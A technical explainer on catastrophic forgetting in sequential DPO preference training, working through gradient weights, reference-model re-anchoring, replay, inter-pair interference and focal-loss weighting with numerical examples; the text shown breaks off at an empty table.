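# Uniform loss weighting and the overwriting of earlier preferences in sequential preference training

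## Training on one set of preferences after another

Sequential preference training trains a language model on one set of human preferences and then on another. The later round can undo part of what the earlier one achieved. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on up to 9,000 human judgments about which of two answers is less harmful. They then trained it on up to 9,000 judgments about which answer is more helpful, and measured its harmlessness again. After the harmlessness round, the model leaned further towards the harmless answer than the original model did on 67.0% of the test pairs. After the helpfulness round, that share fell to 61.4%. The average lean towards the harmless answer, on a scale explained below, fell from 0.925 to 0.707.

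The untouched model scores 50% on this test by construction, so the helpfulness round erased about a third of the model's earlier gain. The harmlessness round had lowered the helpfulness score to 38.1%, and the helpfulness round then raised it to 57.8%. Bhandari and colleagues list a single random seed, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their exact size. They also tested the model on pre-written answers rather than having it write its own, so the figures measure how it ranks texts and only indirectly indicate how it would behave in conversation.

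### Preference pairs and stages

The training data in this experiment consists of preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred and one as rejected. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected the pairs for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers talked with a model and saw two responses at each turn. Those on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest response. Those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the other response is marked as preferred.

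Helpfulness and harmlessness are in tension, since a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. Bai and colleagues trained preference models, separate models that score responses, and found that one trained mainly on either quality did much worse than chance on the other. Preference models trained on a mixture of both datasets learned both qualities, so the two datasets can be reconciled. Bhandari and colleagues found that their two training sets shared fewer than 1% of prompts and that no pair had opposite labels in the two sets, so nothing in the helpfulness data directly contradicted a particular harmlessness judgment.

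Even if mixing works, practical constraints often keep developers from pooling all the data and retraining from the start whenever a new dataset arrives. *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) cites the time and computing power that full retraining takes, and privacy concerns that may make the old data unavailable. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) stresses that new preferences keep arriving. An assistant may begin with general helpfulness and later move into medicine, law or customer service, each with its own idea of a good answer. Sometimes the order is part of the design, as in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which started with models trained only for helpfulness and then trained them for harmlessness.

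A stage here is one period of training on one preference dataset in such a sequence. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage commercial pipeline built at Thomson Reuters on a large open model. Stage 1 covers a broad mixture of preferences. Stage 2 starts from the resulting model and specialises it in planning, using search tools and writing sourced research reports. To avoid eroding the gains of stage 1, the developers gave stage 2 a lower learning rate, a single pass through the data and a stronger pull towards a frozen copy of a model. All three precautions slow changes to the model as a whole and treat every training example the same way.

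Training a model on new tasks can make it lose its ability on past ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, credit the term to McCloskey and Cohen (1989). They trace the problem to ordinary training's assumption that all examples come independently from one fixed source, which a sequence of tasks breaks. In one of their experiments, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. The network reached 89% accuracy after five passes through all the data shuffled together. When it trained on the tasks one after another, with five passes through each, it finished at 43%, lower than the 53% it reached with one pass through each.

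The Llama model stayed above its baseline on harmlessness, so "catastrophic" overstates its loss. Most disputes about preference training concern partial losses like this one.

### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For one pair it is

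loss = −log σ(r)

with

r = β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response y given x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a frozen reference model assigns to it. β is a positive constant that the developer chooses, and log is the natural logarithm. The logistic function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)) turns the margin r, which can be any number, into the confidence p = σ(r), which is between 0 and 1.

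The formula comes from an older way of training on preferences, in which a developer first fits a reward R(x, y) to human judgments and then searches for the model that maximizes reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the model's distance from the reference model. The exact solution is a model whose probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β). Rafailov and colleagues solved this for the reward, which equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, leaving r. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, the probability that a person prefers the first of two options is σ of the difference in their rewards. So p is the probability of the human label according to the model, and −log p is the usual penalty for assigning that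 label too low a probability.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −45, and after some training the model gives them −48 and −46. The preferred response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 1, so with β = 0.3, the value in the Llama experiment, r = 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The confidence is then about 0.71, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 (its value at r = 0) to 0.34. Yet the model still assigns the rejected response the higher probability. A positive margin shows only that the model has moved in the right direction relative to the reference. The 67.0% and 61.4% above are the percentages of pairs with a positive margin, not of pairs that the model ranks correctly.

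In this example, raising β to 0.9 would give the same margin of 0.9 with a log-probability shift of 1 instead of 3. With a larger β, the model therefore reaches a low loss while staying closer to the reference, which is the "stronger pull" in the Thomson pipeline.

### Choosing the reference model

For a single stage, Rafailov and colleagues use the model from which preference training starts as the reference model, normally one that has already learned from example answers. A second stage could use either the original model from before stage 1 or the model as it stands when stage 2 begins. Using the latter is re-anchoring, which *TPMM-DPO* (2026) writes as π_ref(t+1) = π_t, where t numbers the rounds of training. A software default can also amount to re-anchoring if it is repeated at each stage. In the runs documented in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), the configuration files named no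 reference model, and the training software froze a copy of the model as it stood when DPO began.

The choice of reference model changes what the margin measures. Re-anchoring makes the reference identical to the current model, so every pair, including those the model mastered in stage 1, has a margin of zero and a confidence of 0.5 at that moment. In the worked example, the pair with r = 0.9 would drop to r = 0 without any change in the model.

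Papers disagree on whether the previous stage's model or the original model is the better reference for preventing forgetting. *φ-DPO* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, favours the previous stage's model because a pull towards it discourages the new model from drifting away from what it last learned. The original model has none of stage 1's training, so a pull towards it can work against the preferences one wants to keep. *TPMM-DPO* warns that any error in one stage's model becomes part of the next stage's objective and may grow from round to round. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that updating the reference each round beat a fixed one by a large margin, though the variety of the model's solutions shrank quickly. Every round there had the same goal of solving mathematics problems, so the comparison tested learning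 and hardly tested retention. With either reference, the DPO loss compares the new model with the reference only on the pairs in the current data, so it includes no direct check on prompts from earlier stages.

Bhandari and colleagues re-anchor for training but compute all reported margins against the untouched base model, which keeps scores from different stages on one scale.

### Adapters and replay

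Many of these experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA), a method from *LoRA* (2021) that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices in each layer. In the Llama experiment, the adapters hold about 1% of the model's parameters, and stage 2 continues training the adapters from stage 1.

Replay means mixing stored examples from earlier stages into the current training data. Li and colleagues put a random 20% of each finished task's data into a buffer of fixed size, discard the oldest examples when it is full, and shuffle the buffer together with the new task's data. Zhang and colleagues keep 1%. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, who call the store an episodic memory, warn that a model trained directly on a small one will overfit to it. Replay also brings back the privacy problem because it requires keeping the old data, and Li and colleagues list a version without it as future work. Old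 pairs enter the later loss only through replay, so without it they have no weight to adjust.

### Measuring what survives

To measure forgetting, researchers test the model after each stage on every task it has been trained on so far and record the scores in a table. The entry m(i, j) is the score on task j after stage i, and N is the number of tasks. The numbers below are invented.

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Legal drafting |
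|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 80 | – | – |
| After stage 2 | 70 | 75 | – |
| After stage 3 | 62 | 71 | 78 |

Last performance is the mean of the bottom row, the average of m(N, j) over all tasks: (62 + 71 + 78)/3 = 70.3.

Average performance is the mean of the row means, with each row mean covering only the tasks trained so far. The row means are 80, 72.5 and 70.3, so average performance is 74.3. It includes results from earlier stages of training, whereas last performance measures only the final model.

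Backward transfer is the average, over the first N − 1 tasks, of each task's final score minus its score at the end of its own stage, m(N, j) − m(j, j). Negative values mean forgetting. Harmlessness went from 80 to 62 and helpfulness from 75 to 71, so backward transfer is (−18 − 4)/2 = −11. In the Llama experiment, which has one earlier task, backward transfer is −5.6 percentage points on the accuracy measure.

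Backward transfer can mislead when read alone. A model that learned nothing and scored 50 on every task at every stage would have a backward transfer of zero, better than the −11 above, but a last performance of only 50. Averaging can also make a large loss on one task look smaller when the loss on another is mild, as it does here. Comparisons between papers are riskier still, because their tables contain different kinds of scores. Li and colleagues use two measures of word overlap with a model answer, and scores from another language model acting as judge. Zhang and colleagues, who call last performance "average accuracy" and average performance "average incremental accuracy", use scores from preference models and classifiers.

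### The claim that equal pressure causes forgetting

Li and colleagues argue that standard losses cause a model to overwrite well-established knowledge because they "apply equal learning pressure to all examples indiscriminately", whether the examples are new or old, easy or hard. Replay alone does not solve this, they say, since repeatedly training on pairs the model has already mastered can itself cause drift. They propose reducing the weight of each pair's loss as the model becomes more confident in that pair, a method they call "adaptive attention to uncertainty". "Attention" here refers to the weighting of examples in the loss, not to a transformer's attention layers.

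The claim has an arithmetic part and a causal part. Anyone can check the arithmetic against the formula, and Rafailov and colleagues had already described the DPO update as carrying a weight that varies from pair to pair. The causal part is harder to verify. DPO's loss uses a pair's margin, which depends on the reference model, but it doesn't record the pair's age or how well the model had once learned it. Li and colleagues call their reference "the unadapted reference model", which could mean either the original model or the one at the start of each stage. The second stage of the Llama experiment also included no harmlessness pairs, so the loss gave them no weight at all, yet the model still got worse on them.

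## How the standard loss divides its pressure and how old judgments are overwritten

Training lowers a loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, a vector of how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. A preference pair's influence on the model depends on its contribution to this gradient, which can be derived exactly with a few lines of calculus.

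### The weight on each pair

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(r). The slope of the logistic function is σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), so the slope of log σ(r) is 1 − σ(r), or 1 − p. Therefore

d(loss)/dr = −(1 − p)

The reference model stays frozen, so the margin depends on the parameters only through the two log-probabilities that the model in training assigns. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters,

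∇r = β [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the product of the two:

∇loss = −β(1 − p) [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

The bracket is a direction in parameter space, and a small step along it raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The number in front, β(1 − p), is the pair's gradient weight. Rafailov and colleagues give the same formula, with 1 − p written as σ of the rejected response's reward minus the preferred one's. The formula in their main text is correct, but the derivation in their appendix swaps the two responses in the intermediate lines and ends with a weight that grows with confidence.

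| Confidence p | Margin r | Loss | 1 − p | Gradient weight at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

The standard DPO loss gives a pair less weight as the model's confidence in it grows. A pair at confidence 0.1 has 90 times the weight of a pair at 0.99, so the claim that DPO applies equal pressure to all examples is literally false.

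The reference model enters the gradient only through p. The factor 1 − p restrains DPO's updates by shrinking as p rises. Without it, each update would push the two log-probabilities apart with the same force however far the model had already moved. Rafailov and colleagues tried such a loss, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The resulting model, asked to summarize Reddit posts, mostly repeated the word "when". They attribute this to the loss lowering the rejected response's probability without limit.

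However, the weight never reaches zero. Zhang and colleagues object that DPO keeps widening margins without bound, and that replaying old pairs widens those pairs' margins further until the model overfits them. If a single pair is trained by plain gradient descent, with β and the learning rate both equal to 1 and a margin gradient of constant length 1, we can estimate the margin's growth by treating the steps as continuous. Starting from 0, the margin reaches 2 after about 8 steps, 4 after about 58 and 6 after about 408. Under these conditions, a well-learned pair's margin still grows, but very slowly.

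### What the loss leaves out

Li and colleagues' claim that DPO "treats every sample with equal force" holds only in a weaker sense. Training minimizes the average loss over a batch of pairs, and every pair has the same coefficient in that average. Rafailov and colleagues' published code for the loss takes five inputs: the log-probabilities under the trained model, the log-probabilities under the reference model, the positions of the preferred responses, the positions of the rejected responses, and β. None of these indicates a pair's stage, its age, or whether the model had mastered it before. Two pairs with the same p therefore have the same weight, even if one is new and the other is a judgment that the model held firmly last month and has since half lost.

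Confidence is also a poor measure of how well the model has learned a pair, because it measures only the change from the reference model. Suppose the reference model already gives a preferred response a log-probability 20 higher than the rejected one, and training has not changed either. The margin is 0 and 1 − p is 0.5. For the pair in the earlier worked example, which the model still ranks the wrong way round, 1 − p has fallen to 0.29. DPO therefore gives more weight to the pair that the model has ranked correctly all along. A pair that training has not changed gets the same weight whether or not the reference model ranked it correctly.

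### What re-anchoring does to the weights

Since re-anchoring resets every margin to 0, every pair starts the stage with a gradient weight of β/2, whether the model has mastered it or never seen it. For this one step "equal pressure" is true almost to the letter. (The bracketed vectors can still differ in length.)

Keeping the original model as the reference would preserve a difference in weight between old pairs and new ones. After the harmlessness stage of the Llama experiment, Bhandari and colleagues measured an average margin of 0.925 on harmlessness pairs and −0.508 on helpfulness pairs. At those margins, the weight 1 − p is 0.28 and 0.62. If they had trained against the original model and replayed some harmlessness pairs, a typical new pair would have started stage 2 with more than twice the weight of a typical old one, though the weight at an average margin is only a rough guide to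 the average weight. A pair's weight reflects past learning only through the gap between the model and its reference. Re-anchoring closes that gap, so both kinds of pair would have started at 0.5.

*sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) makes a respectable case for doing so anyway. The method splits the preference data into chunks and trains on them in turn, using the previous step's model as both starting point and reference. The margin is β times the difference between the trained model's log-ratio, log(π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x)), and the reference model's. Lowering the loss pushes the trained model's log-ratio above the reference's, so the paper describes the reference as a lower bound and argues that a better-aligned reference sets a stricter one. The log-ratio averaged −38.60 for the initial model and −25.10 after one step of training on a different dataset, measured on about 60,000 pairs that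 neither model had trained on.

Their final model averaged 74.31 on four multiple-choice benchmarks, against 72.67 for ordinary DPO on all the data at once. But when they divided the data at random instead of from easy to hard, the stepwise method scored 72.56, no better than ordinary DPO. On this evidence, the order of the data mattered more than the re-anchoring. They also didn't measure whether the model kept the preferences from its first chunk. The "bound" covers only the pairs in the current chunk, and it describes how training tends to behave on average, with no guarantee for any single pair.

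Kim and colleagues also started a second step from the initial model while keeping the improved model as the reference. The starting loss was much higher than when the starting model and the reference were the same, probably because the initial model's log-ratio averaged 13.5 below the reference's. At β = 0.1, that gives a margin of −1.35, a loss of about 1.58 and a 1 − p of about 0.79. Weights at the start of a stage can therefore be above or below the middle value, depending on both the starting model and the reference. Kim and colleagues chose to start from the reference for stability.

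Measurements by Kim and colleagues suggest a risk in combining re-anchoring with replay. After the second step, which trained on those 60,000 pairs, their average log-ratio rose from −25.10 to 84.35. The researchers suspect overfitting and advise against using such a model as a reference on the same pairs. At β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper, the rise corresponds to an average margin of about 11, where the weight is practically zero. Margins in a real network evidently grow much larger than the single-pair calculation suggests. Gradients from thousands of pairs can point in similar directions, and many optimizers enlarge small gradients.

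In stepwise training each chunk appears once, so the reference has never trained on the current pairs. With replay, it has already trained on the replayed pairs. Re-anchoring resets their margins to 0, and training then widens a gap that may already be large. In the single-pair calculation, reaching a total margin of 4 took 58 steps against one reference, but takes about 17 with a re-anchoring at margin 2. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both worry that replay overtrains pairs the model already ranks well, and this concern is much stronger when each stage resets the reference.

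Resetting also has an advantage, since it makes a replayed pair's weight respond to recent drops in its margin. Suppose an old pair enters stage 2 with a margin of 2 against the original model, and the margin then falls by 0.3. Against the original reference, the margin is now 1.7 and the weight, 1 − p, is 0.15, so training pushes the margin back up only weakly. Against the reset reference, the margin is −0.3 and the weight is 0.57, nearly four times as large.

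### How one pair's update changes another pair's margin

All pairs share the same parameters, so a step taken for one pair generally moves the margins of others. Call the old pair o and the new pair n, and write g_o and g_n for the gradients of their margins. With learning rate η, one step on the new pair changes the parameters by η(1 − p_n) g_n. A small change in the parameters changes the old margin by the inner product of that change with g_o, so

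Δr_o ≈ η (1 − p_n) ⟨g_o, g_n⟩

The inner product ⟨g_o, g_n⟩ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. The interference on the old pair is the learning rate times the new pair's weight times this inner product of the two margin gradients. The weight here is 1 − p_n rather than β(1 − p_n) because each margin gradient already contains a factor of β. The two weights are equal when β = 1. Replacing g_o with g_n in this formula gives the new pair's gain, η(1 − p_n)|g_n|².

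The approximation drops terms of order η², so it describes small steps. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) applies the same expansion to the losses of whole tasks, using "interference" for updates that raise an old task's loss and "synergy" for updates that lower it. For preference pairs, the loss is a less sensitive measure of this damage than the margin, because a pair that the model ranks confidently can lose a lot of margin before its loss rises much. A drop of 0.3 from a margin of 2 raises the pair's loss by only 0.04, while the same drop from a margin of 0 raises it by 0.16.

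Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study the same kind of influence at the level of the model's predictions. In the version that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out, the change in the log-probabilities for one prompt after a step on another is, apart from the learning rate and a sign, a product of three matrices or vectors:

- A depends on the model's current predictions for the prompt under observation.
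- K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how far the two prompts' outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way.
- G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's outputs on the training example.

The DPO weight is part of G. A new weighting can make G larger or smaller, but it doesn't directly change K, which represents the overlap between the examples and depends on the current network and the two texts. The formula applies directly to a single predicted token. A full response is a sequence of predictions that depend on one another, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* analyzes only the first token.

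Each margin gradient is the difference between two responses' gradients, so the inner product splits into four parts. It rises with the overlap between the two preferred responses and between the two rejected ones, and it falls with the overlap between either pair's preferred response and the other pair's rejected one. This second kind of overlap lets new data damage an old judgment without contradicting it. For example, the preferred response in an old harmlessness pair may be a polite refusal of a dangerous question, while the rejected response in a new helpfulness pair is a polite refusal of a harmless one. Both labels are reasonable because the prompts differ. But if the network produces both refusals with much the same parameters, training that makes the second less likely also makes the first less likely.

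### Two pairs worked through

Let β and the learning rate equal 1, let both margin gradients have length 1, and let their inner product be −0.6, so the angle between them is about 127 degrees. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple. Bhandari and colleagues measured far weaker opposition between whole objectives, whose average gradients were nearly at right angles.

The new pair starts at a margin of 0, so its weight is 0.5. One step raises its margin by 0.5 and changes the old pair's margin by 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.3.

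If replay adds the old pair to the same step and its margin is 2, its weight is 0.119. It raises its own margin by 0.119 and lowers the new pair's by 0.119 × 0.6, or 0.071. The old margin therefore changes by −0.3 + 0.119 = −0.181. Replay offsets only about 40% of the drop because the old pair's high margin gives it a small weight. Focal weighting would make that weight even smaller. With re-anchoring, the old pair's margin starts at 0 and its weight is 0.5, so its margin changes by −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2.

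| One step on | Weight of old pair | Change in old margin | Change in new margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pair only | none | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Both pairs, old margin at 2 | 0.119 | −0.181 | +0.429 |
| Both pairs, after re-anchoring | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The drawback of re-anchoring, shown in the last column, is that the new pair learns less than half as fast as it did alone. Averaging the two losses in a batch instead of adding them would halve the figures in the lower two rows and leave their proportions unchanged.

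Replay against the original reference protects the old margin better than a single step suggests, because the old pair's weight rises as its margin falls, and the new pair's weight falls as its margin grows. With the gradients held fixed, the old margin falls from 2 to 1.82, 1.72, 1.68 and 1.67 over the first four steps, then begins to rise at the fifth. By the fourth step, the new pair's margin has reached 1.15. Without replay, the same progress on the new pair would have lowered the old margin by 0.69 instead of 0.33. A confident old pair starts with a small weight, so its margin falls at first, but it stops falling once the old pair's weight reaches 0.6 of the new pair's.

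### What a different weight can and cannot change

Go back to the new pair alone and halve its weight. One step now raises the new margin by 0.25 and lowers the old one by 0.15. Two such steps land in the same place as the single step before. Dividing the interference formula by the formula for the new pair's own gain makes the reason plain:

Δr_o / Δr_n = ⟨g_o, g_n⟩ / |g_n|²

The learning rate and the weight both cancel, so in the example the old pair loses 0.6 units of margin for every unit the new pair gains. Changing the weight on a single new pair changes the speed of learning but not this ratio. This holds only while the gradients stay roughly fixed, and over a long run they change as the parameters move.

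Common optimizers weaken even the effect of the weights' overall scale on training speed. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop by default, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. Multiplying every pair's weight by the same constant therefore leaves the steps almost unchanged after a short adjustment. A pair's weight still matters relative to other pairs' weights and to those in recent steps.

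Weighting can nonetheless reduce forgetting, by three routes that leave the formula intact.

One way to protect the old pair is to stop sooner. Raising the new pair's margin from 0 to 2 cuts its loss by 0.57 and lowers the old pair's margin by 1.2. Raising it from 2 to 4 lowers the old pair's margin by another 1.2 but cuts the new pair's loss by only 0.11. Within a fixed number of steps, a weight that falls steeply with confidence will avoid much of that second increase. A shorter run or a lower learning rate would also do this, and the Thomson developers tried to stop early in this way for their whole second stage. A weight, however, can reduce training early on the pairs the model has already learned while training continues on the rest.

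Weights can also shift learning towards new pairs that interfere less with old ones. Suppose two new pairs have margin gradients at right angles to each other. The first gradient has an inner product of −0.6 with the old pair's gradient, and the second has an inner product of 0. With weights of 0.5 each, the new pairs gain 1.0 of margin in total and the old pair loses 0.3. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, they still gain 1.0 in total, but the old pair loses only 0.06. However, the DPO weight depends on confidence, which does not directly measure overlap. A confidence-based rule therefore makes this shift only if the pairs it weights more heavily also interfere less, and the pair with the lower weight remains mostly unlearned.

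The remaining way that weighting affects old preferences is through the replayed pairs, whose weights determine how strongly the old margins recover. Reducing the weight on confident pairs can be harmful here. In the two-pair example, the old pair needed more weight to keep its margin, which re-anchoring provided. But more weight also risks overtraining on a small store of pairs. Ideally, a replayed pair would have a low weight while its margin is intact and a high weight as soon as the margin shrinks, but neither choice of reference does both.

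Without replay, no term of the DPO loss pulls an old margin back. The reference model doesn't do this either, because it enters the loss only on current pairs. Old margins may still hold or improve if the inner products are zero or positive, but that depends on what the new data happen to be. *φ-DPO* gets around this by using pairs in which the preferred response retains earlier knowledge and fits the new task, while the rejected response shows forgetting. These labels, which ordinary helpfulness pairs lack, pull the model towards its earlier behaviour.

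### Unequal scaling inside a pair

Rescaling a pair's loss doesn't change the relative weight of the preferred and rejected responses, because it multiplies both terms by the same number. Some methods scale the two responses separately. In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that an imbalance between gradients destabilizes DPO, and they reweight the gradients to correct it. In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) make the correction separately for each pair.

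They start with the slope of the loss with respect to each response's probability, instead of its log-probability. That slope is inversely proportional to the probability. If the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the slope for the preferred response is a fifth of the slope for the rejected one. They infer that DPO mostly teaches a model to avoid bad answers. To correct this, they multiply β for the preferred response by the ratio of the two probabilities (or of their changes relative to the reference), treating that ratio as a constant when computing the gradient. In their main experiments, they average over tokens and cap the multiplier at 2.

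The imbalance depends on the scale. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that in log-probabilities the two responses have equal and opposite coefficients, as the bracket in the DPO gradient shows. The parameter update is the same whichever scale is used to derive it, so their method is better understood as adding pressure on the preferred response than as removing a bias from the update. The benefit they found is modest. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one preference dataset and compared the two losses at 16 combinations of learning rate and β. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another language model judges the answers, the new loss scored higher in 13 of them with a correction for answer length and in 9 without it. The best corrected scores were 48.3% and 46.4%. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, ordinary DPO scored slightly higher, within the margin of error.

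The extra pressure slightly changes the direction of the new pair's update. Unlike a single weight on the whole pair, it can therefore change how much margin an old pair loses for each unit of margin the new pair gains. That loss would be smaller if the new preferred response overlaps with the old pair in a helpful way, and larger if the overlap is harmful. Chen and colleagues trained in a single stage and did not test which happens.

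## The case for easing off on pairs the model already ranks well

Small weights can still do harm if enough pairs have them. Suppose a batch contains 100 replayed pairs at confidence 0.9 and ten pairs at confidence 0.5, some new and some half-forgotten. DPO gives each high-confidence pair a fifth of the weight of an uncertain one, but the 100 high-confidence pairs together have twice the weight of the other ten (10 against 5, leaving out β). Training on them can hardly lower their losses, but it still moves the parameters that all pairs share, so it can shift the margins of other pairs.

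Li and colleagues want to stop this drift by making the weight fall much more steeply as confidence rises. The rule needs no record of which pairs are old because it depends only on the model's current confidence in each pair. If the model becomes less confident in a pair it had mastered, that pair's weight rises again.

### From object detection to preference pairs

The rule comes from computer vision. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), Lin and colleagues trained networks that classify tens of thousands of candidate regions in each image, nearly all of them empty background. Such a network soon classifies most of the background correctly, but the many small losses from those regions can add up to more than the losses from the few regions that contain objects. Lin and colleagues therefore multiplied each region's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the network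 assigns to the correct label. The constant γ controls how steeply this factor falls as p rises. At γ = 2, the loss for a region with p = 0.9 becomes 100 times smaller.

Li and colleagues apply the same factor to preference pairs, with γ = 2 and with p as the model's confidence in the pair:

loss = −(1 − p)² log p

They call (1 − p)² a gating term. The gate depends on the margin too, so the gradient weight is more than the DPO weight multiplied by the gate. The slope of p with respect to the margin r is p(1 − p), and the product rule gives, for any γ,

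d(loss)/dr = γp(1 − p)^γ log p − (1 − p)^(γ+1)

With the sign reversed and γ = 2, the gradient weight is

(1 − p)³ − 2p(1 − p)² log p

As before, β multiplies this number in the parameter update. The first term is the DPO weight times the gate. The second term is also positive, because log p is negative. It comes from the gate, which shrinks as the model's confidence rises and so lowers the loss a little more.

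| Confidence p | Margin r | Gate (1 − p)² | DPO weight | Focal weight | Focal ÷ DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.697 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0029 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000003 | 0.0003 |

The focal weight equals DPO's near p = 0.30, and is smaller above that confidence and larger below it. The focal loss therefore eases off on pairs the model has mastered and gives somewhat more weight than DPO to the pairs that the model has moved furthest in the wrong direction.

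In the batch of 110 pairs, the mastered pairs have a combined focal weight of 0.29 and the uncertain ones 2.98, so the mastered pairs' share of the total drops from two-thirds under DPO to 9%. If a mastered pair falls from 0.9 to 0.5, its focal weight rises about a hundredfold, while its DPO weight would rise fivefold.

Focal weighting also nearly stops the endless widening of margins that Zhang and colleagues object to in DPO. As the confidence p approaches 1, the weight approaches 3(1 − p)³. In the earlier single-pair calculation, a margin that starts at 0 would take about 84 steps to reach 2 and almost 20,000 to reach 4, compared with 8 and 58 under DPO.

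### A pair at zero margin

Li and colleagues expect the gate to stay close to 1 for new or poorly learned pairs, so that their loss is "nearly identical" to DPO's and delivers the full correction. The gate shrinks for well-learned pairs. The published version of their paper explicitly includes pairs with a margin of exactly zero among the new or poorly learned ones.

At a margin of zero, the gate is 0.25 and the gradient weight is 0.298, about 60% of DPO's. The gate reaches 0.9 only when a pair's confidence falls to about 0.05, which is a margin near −2.9. The example weights of 0.78 and 0.91 in the paper's overview diagram correspond to margins of about −2 and −3, well below a pair's usual margin when training on it begins. The claim therefore holds for pairs that the model has moved a long way in the wrong direction, but an ordinary new pair gets a reduced gradient weight from the first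 step.

Optimizers such as RMSprop largely cancel a reduction that applies equally to every pair, but easing off on pairs the model already ranks well also lowers their weight relative to pairs it ranks less confidently and to other parts of the objective.

The choice of reference model matters more, because it determines which pairs the gate treats as mastered. If margins are measured against the original model, a pair that gained a margin of 2 in stage 1 still has that margin when stage 2 begins, so its focal weight is 0.005, while a new pair with a margin of zero has a weight of 0.298. Li and colleagues want this separation. With re-anchoring, both pairs start at zero with a weight of 0.298, so the gate treats a pair the model has learned firmly the same as one it has never seen.

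Re-anchoring makes the focal loss sensitive to recent damage. If an old pair's margin falls by 0.3 after re-anchoring, its focal weight rises from 0.298 to 0.43, an increase of 44%, while its DPO weight rises from 0.5 to 0.57, or 15%.

Li and colleagues' description of their reference could mean either the original model or the previous stage's model. The example command in the LifeAlign repository trains adapters with β = 0.1 and names no separate reference model. In this case, software for training adapters often saves memory by switching the adapters off and using the remaining network as the reference. That network would be the original model if the adapters still held all the learning from earlier stages, or the previous stage's model if the developers had merged each stage's update into the main weights. Neither the paper nor the repository's instructions specify which applies, so it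 remains uncertain how the gate behaved on replayed pairs in their experiment.

Under the same instructions, every stage begins with supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and then moves to preference training. If those examples are the preferred responses and the reference predates this step, new pairs will already have gained some margin before the focal loss first applies to them, so their weights would start below 0.298.

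### The two-pair example with focal weights

In the earlier example, the old pair has a margin of 2 and the new pair has a margin of 0. Their margin gradients have length 1 and an inner product of −0.6. Replay trains on both pairs in the same step, using the original reference. The focal weight is 0.298 for the new pair and 0.005 for the old pair. The new pair's update lowers the old margin by 0.179 and the old pair's own update raises it by 0.005, so the old margin falls by 0.174 overall. The new margin rises by 0.295.

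| One step with replay, old margin at 2 | Weight of old pair | Change in old margin | Change in new margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.119 | −0.181 | +0.429 |
| Focal loss | 0.005 | −0.174 | +0.295 |

The old pair loses slightly less margin under the focal loss, but only because the whole step is smaller. For each unit of margin that the new pair gains, the old pair loses 0.59 under the focal loss and 0.42 under DPO. It would lose 0.6 with no replay, so replay has almost no effect under the focal loss. If an optimizer scaled the step back up so that the new pair had a weight of 0.5 again, the old pair's margin would fall by 0.29.

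The old pair regaining its weight is central to the case for focal weighting, but a single step can't show this. Repeating the step with the gradients held fixed could show it.

| With replay, gradients fixed | Steps | Old margin | New margin |
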